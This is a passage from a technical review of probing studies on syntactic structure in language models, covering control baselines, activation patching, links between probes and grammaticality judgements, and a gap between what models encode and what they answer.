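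Vigneaux and colleagues used a version of RoBERTa pretrained only on shuffled sentences, which removes the first problem. On this model, their equation explained only 20% of the variance between relations, and the coefficient for distance shrank from −0.252 to −0.002. They conclude that the effects of distance and variety are neither artefacts of their scoring method nor properties of the treebank.

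The control is too weak to support that conclusion. Its UUAS of 9.3 is about what guessing would give, and may come from a processing fault. A probe that recovers about 9% of edges at every distance recovers too few to show whether the method would produce a decline with distance on a working model. A control with a middling score, such as Proj0, would be a better test. If recovery from Proj0 also fell with distance, as seems likely, the decline alone would be little evidence about trained models.

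They also report that fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries dropped from the top of the ranking of relations to near the bottom. They take this as a sign that a normal model learns these relations as short, ordered word sequences. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited because the development data has only 51 edges for fixed expressions. At a rate of 9%, the probe would recover about five of them.

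A convincing result would need a shuffled model whose vectors score at least as well on the probe as static embeddings. This comparison is expensive for current models because it requires training a second model from scratch.

### Holding the tree distance constant

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, built a control into the test sentences instead. They compared questions such as these:

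- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

The embedded subject ("him" or "he") is always one edge from the embedded verb, so a probe that had perfectly learned tree distance would predict the same distance in all three questions. Chen and Chin trained structural probes on 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. At most layers of every model, the predicted distance was longer in the second question and shorter in the third than in the first.

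They argue that this pattern reflects phases, which are units of clause structure in Noam Chomsky's theory and are absent from dependency trees. In their account, words inside the same completed phase have more similar representations.

Two simpler explanations together predict the same pattern. In the second question, "to" separates the subject from the verb, and probes tend to predict longer distances between separated words. In the third, "he" next to a past-tense verb is almost certainly that verb's subject, whereas "him" is usually the object of the verb before it. A probe could learn this from the treebank. Chen and Chin recognise that agreement between "he" and the verb is a problem for the comparison.

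Their second experiment is therefore more persuasive. Using a technique called activation patching, they kept the words of a question unchanged but replaced the model's internal vector for "expect", for example, with the one for "think". Phase theory predicts that this swap should bring the embedded subject and verb closer together and push the subject away from "what", and that the reverse swap should do the opposite. All four changes went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models. If the directions were independent coin flips, we would expect that result in fewer than one of the 13 models.

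The vectors of later words thus depend on what kind of clause the main verb introduces, and no property of the printed words can explain the change. But the model could have learned what tends to follow each verb, and the altered vector would then change its expectations about the next words, so the result doesn't establish that phases are the right description. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model uses the altered distances when it predicts text.

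### Probe scores and grammatical judgements

A structure is encoded if a probe can extract it from a model's vectors, and used if the model's output depends on it. If models used the trees that probes recover, one might expect models with higher probe scores to make better grammatical judgements.

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this on 32 models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. They measured grammatical judgement with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. They trained three kinds of syntactic probe on each model:

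- the structural probe
- a variant that rotates the vectors and rescales each coordinate
- a probe that picks out each word's head

Before training, they subtracted each word's input vector from its vectors at the later layers, to reduce the influence of word meaning.

They also needed to control for the general quality of the vectors, since a better model might do well on both tests without using any tree. Their control probe predicts the distance between two words in GloVe's static space. It covers only pairs with the same part of speech, so that it can't succeed by separating nouns from verbs.

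None of the three syntactic probes significantly predicted overall accuracy on BLiMP. A 10-point higher UUAS on the structural probe was associated with only a 1.3-point higher BLiMP accuracy (p = 0.12), and the head probe showed no relationship with accuracy.

Of the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, only anaphor agreement (the choice between words like "himself" and "themselves") had a significant relationship with any syntactic probe. But the control probe, which was trained on word similarity rather than syntax, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms. With so many comparisons, a single significant result could easily be a coincidence.

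Agarwal and colleagues then compared the probe with the model on individual sentences. To choose between "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and "The prints of every vase aggravates Nina", a model has to connect the verb with "prints". They checked whether the probe found that edge and whether the model preferred the correct sentence. In three of four difficult sets, the two results disagreed on roughly 40% to 60% of the pairs for most models. If the probe and the model were each right 60% of the time, independently of each other, they would disagree on 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the pairs, so the observed rates are about what one would expect if the two were unrelated.

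The comparison between models is less conclusive. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, but with only 32 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.57, so a moderately strong relationship is still possible. The models also had similar scores, with UUAS mostly between 65 and 80 and BLiMP accuracy mostly between 78% and 86%. An untrained transformer would be near 50% on BLiMP and, judging by multilingual BERT, would have a UUAS in the fifties. Adding a few untrained copies would probably produce a strong correlation, even if probe scores only distinguished trained models from untrained ones and were useless for ranking good models.

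### Measuring both on the same items

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, compared what a probe can extract from a model with the model's answers to the same questions. Mary is the one who leaves in "John told Mary to leave", but John is the one who leaves in "John promised Mary to leave". Choosing the noun nearest to "leave" therefore gives the right answer after "told" and the wrong one after "promised".

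They wrote 48 items in English, Chinese and German, half of each kind, and tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They compared each model's answers with the best linear probe they could find at any layer. These are some of the results, as percentages:

| Model and task | Type of sentence | Model's answers | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, questions | "promised" | 25.0 | 90.3 |
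| Qwen3-14B Instruct, paraphrases | "told" | 95.8 | 100 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct, paraphrases | "promised" | 58.3 | 100 |

The larger model answers nearly all the "told" items correctly but does little better than chance on "promised". A linear probe separates both kinds perfectly. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models encode the right answer but default to the nearest noun when they have to produce it.

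They also applied the model's own output layer to the vectors of its intermediate layers. This method trains no probe, so it cannot learn anything from the labels. In all seven models, the best layer by this measure scored at least as high as the model's answers and no higher than the best probe.

That ordering is partly a result of the method, because the probe's score is the maximum over every layer and five choices of input vectors, while the model's answers are averaged over two tasks. On 48 items, the score of a single probe performing at chance would have a standard deviation of about 7 points around 50%, so the best of many would probably exceed 60% by luck. The best probes on Gemma-4 E4B (60.4%) and Llama-3.2-1B Instruct (62.5%) are therefore weak evidence that those models encode anything. The perfect scores on Qwen3-14B are much too high to be luck.

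A probe could still reach 100% by learning which verbs behave like "promise", since the items within a language differ mainly in the main verb. The probe, rather than the language model, would then be using the verb to choose between John and Mary. Control tasks address this problem, which is as relevant to a 14-billion-parameter model as it was to ELMo.

### The move away from probing

The review by Graichen and colleagues shows that researchers used probes less as the limitations of probes became better known. The number of probing studies on BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after a journal published Belinkov's critique. Graichen and colleagues suggest that such criticism contributed to the decline. Other causes probably contributed too, because overall research on syntax in transformers peaked in 2022 and researchers were shifting their attention to left-to-right models.

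Much of the newer work examines a model's internal components, such as individual neurons or attention heads. Of 140 studies of this kind, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. But only 19% of the studies in the review intervened on a model, for example by changing a vector and observing the effect. The rest were observational, so they cannot show that a model uses the information they found. In one of the studies that did intervene, researchers shifted some of Gemma 2B's internal activations for Spanish sentences towards those for English ones, which flipped the grammatical number of the verb it predicted.

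The review's 85% success rate for probing studies combines studies with and without a control. A UUAS of 60 counts as a success if the researchers call it one, even though Hewitt and Manning got almost the same score from Proj0, their random BiLSTM baseline. The figure would be more useful if the review recorded which baseline each study used and by how much the trained model beat it.
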